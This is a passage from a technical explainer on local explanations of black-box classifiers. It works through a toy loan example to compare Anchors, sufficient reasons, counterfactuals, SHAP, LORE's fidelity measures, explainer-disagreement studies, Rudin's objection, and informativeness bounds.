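| A, or any other single answer | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
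| A and S, or J and C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| one from each pair, such as A and J | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Adding S to A doesn't raise the precision, because both answers rule out the same route to approval. Adding a condition can even lower the precision. For example, the bank also refuses an applicant who owns a car but otherwise resembles ours. With no conditions, "deny" is right for 9 of the 16 inputs. With the condition "owns a car", it is right for only 3 of 8. A search therefore can't rely on longer rules being more precise.

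Precision also depends on who applies. Suppose each question gets a "yes" from 10% of applicants, independently of the others. Then "not over 25 → deny" has a precision of 0.99. If each question instead gets a "yes" from 90% of applicants, the precision falls to 0.19, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

A weaker form of the relation between reasons and reversals still holds when the reasons are probabilistic. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves an initial duality result between probabilistic reasons and sets of features whose change alters the decision with a probability above a stated threshold.

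### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known method that searches for such reasons with queries alone. It defines an anchor as a rule that is true of x and has a precision of at least τ, which is set to 0.95. Many rules may qualify, so the method looks for the one with the highest coverage, the probability that the rule applies to a random input. For example, the anchor for a positive rating of "This movie is not bad" consists of the words "not" and "bad". The classifier will almost always rate a sentence containing both words as positive, but the anchor gives no information about sentences missing one or both.

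The search builds rules one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of x. Discard any extension whose coverage is no better than that of the best anchor already found.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the ten best.
4. If a candidate's precision is above τ with high confidence, and its coverage beats the best anchor so far, record it as the new best. Go back to step 2 until no candidates are left.

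Step 3 uses most of the queries. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines with unknown rates of winning. Each pull draws an input that satisfies the rule, submits it to the classifier and counts as a win if the decision is the same as for x. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples the one with the highest average and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit. Clearly bad rules therefore use few queries. The algorithm selects the best ten rules on the same principle.

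If all inputs to the loan classifier are equally likely, the four one-condition rules each have a precision of 0.75, which is below the threshold τ. The four sufficient reasons have two conditions each, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4, and Anchors would return one of them. If we lowered τ to 0.7, Anchors would instead return a one-condition rule, such as "not over 25 → deny", with a coverage of 1/2.

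Both quantities depend on how the program generates inputs. For tables, it keeps the values in the rule and takes the rest from another row. For images, it keeps some patches and puts a different picture behind them. In one example, a network kept labelling such collages "beagle" when the dog was underwater or had a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that these images are bizarre, but they show that the network can apply the label without the animal's legs in the picture.

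On three tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier, anchors built from one part of the data had an average precision of between 93.4% and 99.7% on new cases. But the average anchor covered only a minority of cases, ranging from 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested to 28.6% for a model of loan repayment.

Cases near the boundary between two decisions get the longest anchors. One person in Ribeiro and colleagues' data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning over $50,000, and the anchor used nine of the person's twelve features, including being married, being a husband and being male. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more helpful in these cases.

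Anchors can also contradict each other, since two anchors with 95% precision for opposite decisions can apply to the same input. Sufficient reasons cannot conflict in this way, because the classifier returns only one label for each input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts between anchors unlikely and would warn the user if one occurred.

### What a guarantee costs in queries

Suppose a classifier has 30 yes/no features and someone proposes a reason that fixes five of them. The other 25 are free, so there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 completions. With only query access, we have to try every one to be certain that the reason suffices, because a single completion with a different decision would refute it, and any completion we skip could be that one.

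Sampling takes much less computation. If we draw 1,000 completions at random and the decision never changes, we can be 95% confident that the error is below about 0.3%. If the error were 0.3% or more, the probability of seeing no exceptions in 1,000 draws would be at most 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. But 0.3% of 33.5 million is still about 100,000 combinations. The bound also holds only for the distribution we sampled from. If we set the free features by coin flips, exceptions could still be common among the bank's customers.

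Counterfactuals take fewer queries to check. We need only one query to see whether a change reverses the decision. To show that the change is minimal, we only need to test its smaller parts, so for {A, S} we would try A alone and S alone. Even checking that no change to one or two of the 30 features would reverse the decision takes only 30 + 435 = 465 queries. The number grows quickly for larger changes, but people rarely want advice that involves changing ten features.

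The 0.3% bound has another condition, which is that we pick the rule before drawing the sample. A program that compares thousands of rules on one sample will tend to find a rule that looks good by luck. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues deal with this by drawing enough inputs to judge all the short rules at once. They consider every rule with at most k conditions, all of them true of x, that predicts b(x) where it applies and the opposite decision elsewhere. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution under stated restrictions, then finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. The sample size they need is:

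m ≥ (2/ε²) × [k ln d + ln(2/δ)]

Here d is the number of features, ε is the allowed excess error and δ is the chance of failure. For 30 features, five conditions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,100 inputs, which is a practical number. The average precision error is then at most ε above the smallest share of mistakes that any such rule makes. As Koriche and colleagues stress, this bound applies to an average over cases, so it need not hold for the particular person who asked.

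In the loan case, the rules "not over 25 → deny, otherwise grant" and "not over 25 and not a clerk → deny, otherwise grant" are each wrong on 5 of the 16 inputs. The solver may therefore return either, although the first has a precision of 0.75 and the second a precision of 1. A rule that has to predict grants as well as denials is penalized for every denial it doesn't cover, and that penalty has nothing to do with why the bank refused this applicant.

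Koriche and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for 25 datasets, with at most five conditions per rule. The average precision error was below 20% on 20 of the datasets and below 10% on nine. Anchors did worse on every dataset. On credit approval data, for example, its error was 0.97, compared with 0.12 for the method. The solver often used its full limit of 60 seconds per case, while Anchors needed less than a second. A simplified version took much less time than the full one and did about as well on 11 datasets.

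The comparison with Anchors is hard to trust. An error of 0.97 means that the rule nearly always led to the opposite decision, and Koriche and colleagues say that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a decision other than b(x). Ribeiro and colleagues' definition doesn't allow this, so the software may be at fault. Koriche and colleagues also report a tolerance of 99% for the bandit algorithm, where Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.1. If these are the same setting, the search would have accepted almost any candidate.

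The experiment also used odd test inputs. It split each attribute into three ranges and set all the yes/no features at random. If each range became its own feature, as seems likely, five of the eight possible settings for an attribute such as income would put a person in no range or in more than one.

### With the model, or with only a file

All these difficulties come from treating the classifier as a black box. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier explanation is with access to the model. It proposes a query language in which users specify the kind of explanation they want, much as they would write a database query, so nobody has to program a new method for each kind.

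Two of the language's basic tests, AllPos and AllNeg, check whether every completion of a partial form gets a positive or a negative decision, respectively. For the form with "no" for A and J and two blanks, AllNeg is true. A minimal sufficient reason for a denial is a part of the applicant's form that makes AllNeg true and contains no smaller part that does. The language can also express smallest reasons, minimal reversals, and whether a feature belongs to some reason or to every reason. An earlier language, FOIL, could not express "smallest sufficient reason" even for decision trees.

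If AllPos and AllNeg can be computed quickly from the model, as they can for decision trees and certain logic circuits, you can answer any fixed yes/no question in the language with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. The bank could use such a language if its model were of this kind. An outsider could use it only on a surrogate, and the answers may not hold for the bank's model.

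Someone with only a file of past decisions, by contrast, can't generate completions and needs the file to contain enough of them. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. Each case x has a neighbourhood N[x], and the task is to predict the average label in N[x] from a random sample of labelled cases. If N[x] is the set of inputs that satisfy an anchor for x and we label denials as 1, the average is the anchor's precision for "deny".

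Bressan and colleagues prove that this is possible in general only if two numbers are finite. Both numbers are sizes of collections of cases in which no case lies in another's neighbourhood. The first is the size of the largest such collection that the possible classifiers could label in every combination. The second is the size of the largest such collection in which every case has a neighbour with the opposite label. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to their sum. Many small, separate neighbourhoods make both numbers large, and Bressan and colleagues take this as support for an earlier finding that auditing local explanations takes a lot of data. If an anchor applies to 0.1% of applicants, a file of a million decisions contains only about 1,000 that test it.

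The task can be impossible even for someone who knows the classifier completely, because the averages depend on how common each kind of case is. For example, if a bank published its full rule, readers still couldn't calculate the precision of "not over 25 → deny" from the rule alone.

### When many answers are equally valid

The young applicant has four minimal sufficient reasons, all with two conditions, a precision of 1 and the same coverage, so no criterion so far gives a basis for choosing between them. The number of minimal sufficient reasons grows fast as routes to a loan are added. If a bank had ten separate routes with two conditions each, an applicant who failed every condition would have ten minimal reversals and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient reasons.

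This is a good argument for listing reversals instead of reasons, at least for a classifier with this structure. The ten reversals determine all 1,024 reasons, and each is something the applicant might do. The young applicant's two reversals fit into two lines. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest, because the one that helps depends on the person's circumstances.

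When even the reversals are too many to list, an explanation can summarize by feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. In the loan case, all four features are relevant and none is necessary. This summary leaves out the pairs, so it doesn't give the applicant enough to act on, but it does show that no single answer was decisive.

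Arenas and colleagues write that no single notion of explanation suits all users, models and applications. This is true, but it leaves open who chooses, and a bank that chooses can give whichever reason suits it. Suppose a bank lends only to men with jobs and refuses a woman without one. "No job → deny" and "woman → deny" are both minimal sufficient reasons with perfect precision. The bank can truthfully give her the first reason every time, even though it would still refuse her if she found a job.

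The only minimal reversal here is to change both her sex and her job, so a list of reversals would reveal the bank's use of her sex. More generally, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal reversal. An auditor who wants to know whether sex could have played a part in a refusal can therefore search the reversals and skip the possibly enormous list of reasons. But the search must be allowed to change sex. A program that gives advice would sensibly hold sex fixed, so it would find no reversal, and the woman would learn only that nothing she could do would get her the loan.

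## Measuring whether the explanation matches the classifier

The woman the bank refused can't tell from the rule "no job → deny" that the bank took sex into account, but the rule is at least true of the classifier. An explanation that comes from a surrogate or an average may not be. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how well an explanation matches the classifier, and the results depend heavily on which inputs they use for the comparison.

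### LORE's five measures

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets: census records of 48,842 people (adult), records of over 10,000 defendants (compas) and records of 1,000 borrowers (german). They trained three black boxes (a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary) on 80% of each dataset, then explained the decisions on the remaining 20%. Their five measures compare the surrogate tree c with the black box b on different inputs, and the table gives LORE's average over all datasets and black boxes.

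| Measure | Where c and b are compared | LORE's average |
|---|---|---|
| hit | the instance x | 0.962 |
| fidelity | all the inputs used to fit the tree | 0.993 |
| l-fidelity | inputs that satisfy the rule | 0.959 |
| cl-fidelity | inputs that satisfy the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| c-hit | an altered case built from a counterfactual rule | 0.588 |

The fidelity of 0.993 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because it was measured on the same inputs the program used to fit the tree. A tree with enough branches will agree with the classifier on all of those inputs, even if it disagrees elsewhere. A fairer test would compare c and b on a second generated neighbourhood, as Shrestha and colleagues did for their spline.

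The c-hit figure matters most to someone who wants a different decision. The tree and the black box disagreed about the altered case in about four cases out of ten, and in those cases, following the advice would usually not have changed the decision. Four simpler ways of choosing the neighbourhood scored lower, between 0.349 and 0.501. The 2022 version of LORE avoids the problem by submitting each altered case to the black box first.

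Guidotti and colleagues also compared LORE's local trees with one global tree fitted to the whole test set. On the german data, the local trees had a fidelity of 0.988 and the global tree 0.571. The hit rates were much closer, at 0.925 and 0.880.

Most of the difference in fidelity probably comes from how the paper calculates it. The hit rate is a simple share of agreement, but fidelity is an F1 score, which concentrates on one of the two decisions:

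F1 = 2T / (2T + M)

Here T is the number of inputs to which both c and b give that decision, and M is the number on which they disagree. For the global tree, hit and fidelity compare the same two models on the same 200 borrowers. If the models disagree about 24 borrowers and both place 16 in the rarer class, they agree on 88% of cases but F1 is 32/56, or 0.571. These are the reported figures. LORE's neighbourhoods contain equal numbers of both decisions, so class imbalance doesn't lower its F1 score. The hit rates are the better comparison, with 15 mismatches for the local trees and 24 for the global one.

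The paper describes these results as averages over the three black boxes. But LORE's hit rates on german and compas, 0.925 and 0.942, are almost identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for the random forest alone, so they may be for that model only.

LORE had a higher hit rate than LIME in six of nine combinations of dataset and black box. LIME did better in the other three, including the neural network on the adult dataset, where LIME scored 0.998 and LORE scored 0.918. But a high hit rate is easy to achieve, since a surrogate that always predicts "deny" would score 1 for the young loan applicant.

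### Consistency and sufficiency

LORE's measures need a surrogate, so they can't score a list of SHAP values or an anchor. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose two measures that apply more widely. They treat an explanation e(x) as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that the classifier labels "savannah".

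- Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same decision: P[b(x′) = b(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)].
- Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if the program would explain that input differently: P[b(x′) = b(x), given that e(x) is true of x′].

In both probabilities, x′ comes from the population on which people will use the explainer. Averaging over all x gives a score for the whole explainer.

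Suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely, and the bank gives "you are not over 25" as its reason to every young applicant it denies and to nobody else. Six kinds of applicant receive this reason, and the classifier denies all six, so the consistency is 1. But the reason is also true of two kinds of young clerk who own cars and get their loans, so its sufficiency is only 6/8.

The same thing happened with an anchor that Dasgupta and colleagues computed for a person in the adult data. The program gave this anchor to 2,364 people, and the classifier predicted a low income for all of them, so its consistency was 1. The anchor was true of 7,438 people, and 7,049 of them had the same prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95. Sufficiency is another name for the precision that Anchors estimates during its search.

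Consistency is a much weaker requirement. A program that returned "reason 1" for everyone the bank refused and "reason 2" for everyone else would be perfectly consistent without explaining any of the decisions.

SHAP is perfectly consistent for a similar reason. Its values always add up to the classifier's output for x minus the average output, which is a constant, so two people with identical values have the same output and the same decision. But consistency depends only on the sum, so a program that assigned arbitrary values would be just as consistent as long as they added up correctly. For the young loan applicant, whose SHAP values add up to −7/16, it could assign −7/16 to the car and zero to everything else.

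LIME has no such guarantee, because its linear model only approximates the output. Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that two inputs can have the same readable representation, and so the same linear model, but different labels. In the loan case, if LIME uses only applications one change away from the young applicant's, all four weights are zero. They are also zero for a clerk over 25 who owns a car and wants a small loan, because the classifier grants every application within one change of theirs. If the program shows only the weights, these two people get the same explanation for opposite decisions.

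Estimating consistency or sufficiency from a sample requires some explanations to occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer for film reviews that highlighted every word of the review. By definition, it scores 1 on both measures, but no two reviews were the same, so the sample could not confirm this and their estimator gave it 0 on both. They prove that this difficulty is general, since no finite sample can distinguish some explainers with scores of 1 from others with scores of 0.5.

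SHAP has this problem in practice because two people rarely have values that match to the last digit. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of the raw values was between 0 and 0.03, although the true figure is 1. After rounding to one decimal place, the estimate rose to 0.95 on the adult dataset but stayed at 0 on a chess dataset. Rounding also changes what the score measures, because rounded values no longer add up exactly to the output.

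The scores also change with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). A bank that checked its explainer on last year's applicants would have to check it again if the mix of applicants changed.

### When explainers disagree

Many practitioners look for errors more informally, by running several explainers on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered two explanations to disagree if their most important features differed, or if those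 features came in a different order or had the opposite sign. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since the methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The strictest also requires each shared feature to have the same rank and sign. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on a news text dataset, an image dataset and two tabular datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP are the only two of these methods that work on a black box.

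The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a neural network on the compas data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases, meaning that features high on one list tended to be low on the other.
- For news texts, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- For images divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had 95% of their top features in common, and their rank correlation was 0.90.

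Feature agreement was higher than the stricter measures on the COMPAS data, but this means little because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two lists of five chosen at random from seven share 71% of their features on average.

They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve disagreements, people said they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

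The later paper *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these disagreements are expected because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in the same units, and then that they average over unknown features in the same way. Different results count as instability only if they come from repeated runs of the same method with the same settings. The paper also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of attractive properties, including values that add up to the output. The theorem doesn't show how far any two methods will differ on a real decision.

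*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement according to this view. It attributes all disagreement between explanations of the same kind to two choices: how a method fills in the features it hides, and how it treats the joint effects of several features. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ in the first choice, which is why they divided the credit between the car and the garage differently. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the input space where these choices make little difference, so that the explanations agree.

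Another approach is to change the classifier. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different explainers agree about it, with the amount of agreement as an adjustable setting. Only the developer can do this, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing black box. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is good, because LIME and SHAP agree completely in the loan case and both miss the pairs.

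*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier itself to choose between explainers. It takes the features that a local explainer marks as important for many cases and builds rules from them for each class. It can do this with several explainers and keep the one whose rules work best. In tests on 700 black boxes, 50 for each of 14 datasets, being able to choose made a large difference to the quality of the rules. This is more principled than relying on a favourite method, but it chooses an explainer for a whole model, and the explainer with the best rules overall may still be wrong about one applicant.

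Explanations can also disagree because two models reach the same decision in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the explanations of models that make the same prediction for a case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of such pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. The share with at least one difference rose to 87.6% when one model was a linear formula and the other was built from decision trees. In one example, sex was among the top three features for the linear model but not for the tree-based one, so auditors would see a reason to ask about sex discrimination only if they examined the linear model.

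A difference in one of the top three features is easy to produce, because when a dataset has many features, those ranked close to third will often swap places. The result still matters for local surrogates, since a surrogate can pass the hit test by returning the black box's decision for x while relying on features the black box doesn't use. Agreement on many nearby inputs is better evidence, though even that may not distinguish between two features that always change together.

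### Rebuilding the classifier from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a classifier uses its features, one should be able to predict the classifier's output from it. Mayne and colleagues tested this with language models as the predictors. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer use a fixed calculation instead, so that a capable predictor can't make up for a poor explanation.

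For SHAP, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for many training cases.
2. For each feature, sort the cases by their value of that feature, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size and average the SHAP values in each group. This gives a curve that shows, for example, how much each level of income adds to the output.
3. To predict a new case, read off the height of each feature's curve at the case's value and add up the results, together with a constant.

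For LIME, Selbæk and Hammer first convert the weights into contributions by multiplying each weight by the difference between the person's value and the average value, and the remaining steps are the same. They also test two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows the average output as one feature is set to each value in turn and the others stay as they are. Accumulated local effects (ALE) uses small changes instead, which avoids unrealistic combinations of features. Both methods describe the whole classifier rather than one decision.

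The score is R², calculated on new cases against the black box's own output. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor that always returns the average output, and it can be negative for anything worse.

In the loan case with equally likely inputs, the average SHAP value of "not over 25" is −3/16, and the figure is the same for the other three features. Adding the four curves gives the linear surrogate from the discussion of LIME, which has an R² of 4/7, or about 0.57. No sum of separate effects can have a higher R², because the rest of the classifier's behaviour depends on pairs of answers.

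The same example shows why this test doesn't work for a single explanation. The young applicant's own SHAP value for age is −7/64, but the calculation replaces it with −3/16, the average over everyone 25 or younger. If the program gave this applicant a wrong value and an error in someone else's explanation cancelled it out, the curve and the score would stay the same. A good score is a reason to trust the method in general, but this applicant's explanation would still need its own check.

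Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four types of black box. On the real data, SHAP had the highest average R² at 0.798, followed by ALE at 0.713, partial dependence at 0.702 and LIME at 0.540. The gap between ALE and partial dependence was too small to count as a real difference. LIME scored low partly because its software shrinks the weights towards zero. When Selbæk and Hammer let a regression rescale each curve, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose only slightly, to 0.823.

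This ranking depends on whether the features are related to each other. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no sum of separate feature effects summarizes the classifier better than the sum of the partial dependence curves. Consistent with this, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five of their synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features are related, SHAP was better on 12 of 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to state whether the features in the data are related.

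### Metrics that prefer damaged explanations

Several older metrics are also meant to identify the better of two explanations, and Selbæk and Hammer tested them by damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of random noise to each curve. They also made a permuted version by shuffling the heights along the curve, so that, for instance, the effect of a high income ends up at a low one. The table shows how often the intact explanation scored better on each metric, where 0.5 is chance.

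| Metric | What it measures | All damaged versions | Permuted version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | whether replacing the features marked as important changes the output most | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictor (R²) | whether the explanation reproduces the output on new cases | 0.967 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 0.958 | 0.956 |
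| Infidelity | whether the attributions predict the effect of small random changes | 0.738 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | whether a few features get most of the weight | 0.346 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | how little the weight is spread across features | 0.324 | 0.283 |

Infidelity usually scored the noisy explanation as worse than the original, but it scored the permuted explanation as better about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity depends mainly on the size of the attributions, which permuting leaves unchanged. Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged version the better score most of the time, because noise tends to inflate a few features, which makes the explanation look more concentrated.

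Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated an explanation is, not whether it matches the classifier. The problem arises when a benchmark lists them beside measures of faithfulness and readers take every better score as a sign of a better explanation.

Max-sensitivity did well in this test, although a program that gives everyone the same explanation would score well on it, as it would on ABELE's stability score. Max-sensitivity probably detected the damage because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so that a small change in income produces a large change in the explanation. It could miss a false explanation whose curves are smooth.

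The new metric did no better than faithfulness correlation, and the small difference between them could be chance. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test may favour metrics like their own, because it damages the same curves that their metric uses directly. Even if it does, a metric should not score a shuffled explanation above the original.

### Rudin's objection

All these measures assume that an imperfect match can be good enough. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects this assumption for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be an interpretable model that could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and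 the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is wrong. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

Rudin adds that even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the classifier may rely on different features. Her main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race had an effect even after they accounted for age and criminal history. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so race in the linear model may have stood in for a more complicated effect of age and criminal history. The journalists had records of past scores but couldn't query the system, so they couldn't vary age and criminal history directly.

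The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates for a whole model but is less convincing for explanations of a single decision. The rule "not over 25 and not a clerk → deny" doesn't describe the bank's whole classifier, but it is true of every applicant it covers. A counterfactual confirmed with one query is also incomplete but true of the black box. The argument also leaves out black boxes that are opaque only because their owner keeps them secret. An outsider's copy of a secret three-rule model could match it perfectly and still be useful, since the original would remain hidden.

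However, her figure of one wrong explanation in ten is a serious problem for LIME and the original LORE. A program can check whether the surrogate gives the same decision as the classifier for x, but the c-hit results show that a surrogate can pass that check and still be wrong about which changes would alter the decision.

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on her claim that they can be as accurate as black boxes. She reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for such decisions should first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

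Selbæk and Hammer respond to this with their own results. Their black boxes reached an average AUC of 0.917 at predicting the real outcomes, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per feature. Predictors rebuilt from SHAP values reached 0.895. They conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because it is more accurate and its explanations convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions.

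The comparison has other limits too:

- AUC applies only to the eight datasets with yes/no outcomes, which cover subjects such as spam, wine and heart disease. None concerns loans or criminal justice. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which leaves little to distinguish one curve from another.
- They tried one main type of interpretable model. A short list of rules can express that a car helps only clerks, which a sum of curves can't.
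- They compared the models on fixed data. Rudin objects to such comparisons because developers of an interpretable model can find mistakes in the data and correct them. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' 0.017 lead over the additive predictors to interactions between features, which no additive explanation can convey. If they are right, the explanations leave out what makes the black box more accurate. A bank that chose the black box for that extra accuracy could not use SHAP values or partial dependence curves to show an applicant whether an interaction had decided their case.

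## What the recipient learns and can verify

Suppose the bank writes to the young applicant, "We refused your loan because our classifier returned 'deny'." The sentence is true of the classifier, so it would score well on fidelity, but the applicant already knew it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use a similarly empty explanation to argue that an explanation should not only be faithful but also give information beyond the decision. They suspect that a classifier can have useful explanations for all its decisions only if it is simple, and they prove a first version of this claim.

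### Counting the classifiers that remain

Günther and colleagues start with the set F of all classifiers that the recipient considers possible before asking for an explanation. They then compare two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the classifiers in F that give x the same decision as the black box.
- F_explain contains the classifiers in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

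If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. A reason someone made up without looking at the classifier is trivial, however plausible it sounds, because it would have been the same for any classifier.

In the loan case, suppose the applicant knows the four questions on the form but nothing about how the bank uses the answers. Each of the 16 inputs could lead to a grant or a denial, so F contains 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classifiers. The table shows how many are left after various explanations.

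| What the applicant learns | Classifiers left |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | 65,536 |
| the decision, "deny" | 32,768 |
| a rule that repeats all four answers → deny | 32,768 |
| changing only the age and the amount → grant | 16,384 |
| not over 25, not a clerk → deny | 4,096 |
| both minimal reversals, and that there are no others | 32 |
| the four exact SHAP values | 7 |

The rule with two conditions determines the decision for only four inputs. The other 12 include all seven that the bank grants, and the 4,096 classifiers consistent with the rule cover every possible labelling of those 12. The rule is correct and not trivial, but it gives no information about how to get a loan.

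The list of reversals leaves the classifier's decision undetermined only for the five inputs with three or four changes. If the applicant also knows that a "yes" never counts against anyone, those five must be grants, and only the bank's real classifier fits. What a recipient learns therefore depends heavily on what they knew before.

SHAP's place at the bottom of the table is surprising, since its four equal values seemed uninformative. But an applicant who knows that all 16 inputs are equally likely can infer from the total of −7/16 that the bank grants exactly seven of them, and the equality of the values excludes nearly every way of choosing the seven. Finding the classifiers that remain requires searching through all 32,768, and the search would not settle the applicant's main question, because three of the seven remaining classifiers would grant the loan if the applicant changed only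 the age and the amount, and four would not.

A correct explanation can also leave out what the recipient most needs to know, as "no job → deny" did for the woman whose bank lends only to men with jobs. If sex and employment are the only features, eight possible classifiers would refuse her, and the explanation rules out four of them. The remaining four lend to everyone with a job, only to men with jobs, only to women with jobs, or to nobody.

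### Fitting random labels

Counting stops working when a feature such as income can take any value, because the number of possible classifiers is then infinite both before and after the explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how complex the two sets are, using a measure called Rademacher complexity. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes it, this measure is high if a set of functions can fit random labels well. One could estimate it as follows:

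1. Draw n inputs at random.
2. Toss a coin for each input to label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the classifier in the set that agrees best with these labels. Subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divide by n.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

In symbols, with σᵢ for the coin tosses:

R_n(F) = E[ max over g ∈ F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

A set that can fit any labels scores 1. A set with only one classifier scores 0, because that classifier matches half of the coin tosses on average. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict).

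In the loan case with n = 1, the score for a single random input is 1 if the remaining classifiers disagree about it, and 0 on average if they all agree. Given only the decision, they all agree only about the applicant's own input, so the complexity is 15/16. Given the rule with two conditions, they agree about four inputs and the complexity falls to 12/16, so the rule is informative.

An explanation can exclude some classifiers without being informative. A gradient explanation gives the slope of the classifier's score at x for each feature, such as how fast the score rises with income. A decision tree's output is flat except at its boundaries, so the slope is almost always zero. If the recipient knows that the bank uses a tree with three levels of questions, learning that the slope at x is zero lets them exclude only the trees with a boundary through x. The remaining trees can fit random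 labels as well as the full set could.

### When the classifier could be almost anything

Günther and colleagues apply this definition to four common kinds of explanation, assuming that the features are continuous. The table shows their main results.

| Explanation | Not informative if the classifier could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | that the slopes are limited and change slowly |
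| Counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |

The negative results are all proved by taking the classifier that best fits the random labels and altering it away from the sampled inputs until it produces the required explanation. If this is always possible, the explanation does not reduce the set's complexity. For gradients, one bends the function in a tiny region around x to give it the right slope there. A function that stays close to a straight line can still have small, steep wiggles, so a gradient is also uninformative if the recipient knows only that the classifier is roughly linear.

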